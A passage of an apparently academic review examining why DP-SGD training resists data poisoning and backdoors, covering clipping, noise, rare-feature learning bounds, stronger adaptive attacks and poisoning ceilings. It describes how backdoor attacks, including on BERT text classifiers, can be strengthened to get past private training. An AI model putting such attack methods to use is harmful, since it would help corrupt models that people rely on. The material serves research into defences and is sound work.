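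The experiments support clipping more directly than any of the other explanations. Clipping without noise weakened Hong and colleagues' targeted attack and nearly eliminated Du and colleagues' digit backdoor and the text backdoors on IMDb and DBPedia. If clipping is the explanation, enough poisoned examples pushing the model in the same direction should still succeed, as they did in Waheed and colleagues' heaviest attack and in the duplicated-image attack that defeated Hong and colleagues' clipping.

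Clipping doesn't fully explain the gap, since more noise weakened Razmi and colleagues' backdoor with the clipping norm fixed, and mixing images weakened several attacks without any clipping.

### Patterns too rare to learn

A private model might resist a backdoor for the same reason that it does badly on unusual honest examples. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analysed this in a small convolutional network. Each artificial image has two patches. One contains a feature that identifies the class, either a common feature or a rare one, and the other contains random noise. For a feature of length u that appears in a share p of the training data, they prove that the test loss after T steps of DP-SGD is at most

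L₀ · e^(−aΛpu²T/m) + b/(√n · Λp) + c · ms/(Λpu), with Λ = C/(u + w).

Here L₀ is the loss before training, m sets the number of neurons, n is the number of examples, s is the standard deviation of the privacy noise in each update, w is the typical length of the random patch, and a, b and c are constants. The first term shrinks as the network learns the feature. The second is sampling error. The third comes from the privacy noise, and more training doesn't remove it. When p or u is small, the first term shrinks more slowly and the third is larger. A lower bound on the expected loss also rises as features become rarer or weaker.

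The formula suggests that making a trigger more conspicuous helps the attacker by lowering the floor, but only up to a point. Substituting for Λ gives a floor of cms(u + w)/(Cpu). Once u is much larger than w, (u + w)/u is close to 1, and making the trigger stronger barely lowers the floor. A strong trigger in 1% of the images would have ten times the floor of an equally strong feature in 10% of them. A more conspicuous trigger would still be learned faster, because the rate in the first term keeps growing with u.

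*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for two-layer networks. Private training suppresses memorisation of noise patterns, which raises the test error on rare kinds of example more than on the population as a whole. Neither analysis is about poisoning. A backdoored image contains the features of its real class as well as the trigger, and the two conflict, which never happens in Xu and Chen's data. A high upper bound also doesn't prove that a network fails to learn something.

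Xu and Chen present all this as harm. Groups with little data, weak features or large gradients lose the most accuracy, which they describe as unfair. In a test on MNIST at ε = 3, most of the digits that the private network misclassified were badly written. DP-SGD can also reduce robustness, by which they mean resistance to small malicious changes in a test image, not to poison. The noise accumulates in the weights, and an attacker can exploit it. When they shrank the digits by padding three quarters of the image, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on ordinary test images and from 95% to 1% on maliciously altered ones. They give no figures for an ordinary network in this test, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from privacy. An attacker who can choose any trigger might benefit from this weakness even if the model learned nothing from the poison.

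The best evidence that timing matters is Razmi and colleagues' finding that private networks learned the normal task before the trigger, whereas ordinary networks learned the trigger first. The explanation also predicts that private training should hinder learning from unusual legitimate examples as well as poisoned ones, as Oprea and Jagielski's measurements showed. But private training doesn't always stop rare poison. The TREC backdoor, planted in just 25 questions, and the federated backdoor built on rare words both survived noise strong enough to harm the main task.

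### Weak attacks and poor models

Most of the attacks in these experiments did not account for private training, and researchers keep finding stronger ones. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) optimised the planted examples and, in some cases, raised the measured lower bound on ε severalfold. Examples optimised on a small network with ordinary training also worked on larger networks trained with DP-SGD, so an attacker may not need to reproduce the victim's set-up. Borgnia and colleagues tested an actual poisoning attack, gradient matching, and found that adapting it to the noisy training raised its success rate from 1% to 40%.

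There may also be a ceiling on how much poison any defence can withstand. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. The paper proves this for several simple problems, up to a constant factor. One of these problems resembles a network with perfect pretrained features, where n is roughly the number of classes. The ceiling would then be in the thousands for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 50,000 training images, so Razmi and colleagues' result with 500 images on a frozen network is plausible.

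A network trained from scratch needs far more data. If it needed 1,000 images to get a certain target right, the ceiling for that target would be around 50 poisoned images, yet DP-SGD has resisted gradient matching with 500. Either the constant factor is large, or much stronger attacks exist. The attacker in the conjecture can remove honest examples and add any others, which is more freedom than gradient matching has.

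A model can also appear robust because it has learned very little. Some of Hong and colleagues' strongest results came with noise that reduced the model's accuracy by well over half. But poor learning can't explain the text results on DBPedia, where BERT kept 99% accuracy while the backdoor's success rate fell to zero, or the results for the frozen image network, which stayed within three points of its accuracy without the defence.

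Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, deliberately widened the gap by adding a filter to DP-SGD that removes examples with unusual scores. Each score depends on the rest of the data only through the privately trained model, so two data sets that differ in one example still differ in at most one example after filtering, and the proven ε stays the same. The measured ε fell to almost zero in a wide range of audits, with a negligible loss of accuracy. It fell less in some others, but even planted examples designed to get past the filter were less effective than against plain DP-SGD. Modi and colleagues conclude that either the filtered training is more private than the theory predicts, or the audits fail to detect some of the leakage.

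This result also means that the proven ε alone cannot determine how well a model resists current attacks. It is weaker evidence about large-scale poisoning, because a filter that catches one odd example may miss 500 similar ones that have already changed what the model treats as normal.

### What the experiments can separate

The cleanest test so far is to remove the noise. Without noise there is no finite ε, so the privacy guarantee can't explain any protection that remains. That protection must come from clipping, from its side effects on learning, or from a weak attack. Noise also had a separate effect when σ was raised with the clipping norm fixed.

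Readers can fairly easily tell a robust model from a poor one if researchers report both clean accuracy and the private model's error rate on the targets after clean training. Razmi and colleagues did not report that error rate, so their results at very tight clipping remain ambiguous.

Clipping and slow learning are much harder to separate, because clipping is one cause of slow learning. In Xu and Chen's formula, Λ, which contains the clipping norm, affects both the speed of learning and the floor. A better experiment would plant a trigger in some images and an equally rare, equally conspicuous honest feature in others, then train with clipping until the network had learned the honest feature. If the trigger still failed, slow learning couldn't be the reason. None of the experiments on DP-SGD described so far did this.

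Failed attacks also can't show whether poisoners are inherently limited or just haven't found the right method. Nasr and colleagues faced this question with their weakest attack in 2021, and settled it only by giving the attacker more power. When an attacker can only plant data, one successful attack can prove that an earlier estimate of robustness was too high, but repeated failures can't prove that the estimate was right. Some obvious attacks haven't been tried either, such as adapting gradient matching to private training and testing it on a network trained with each example's gradient clipped separately.
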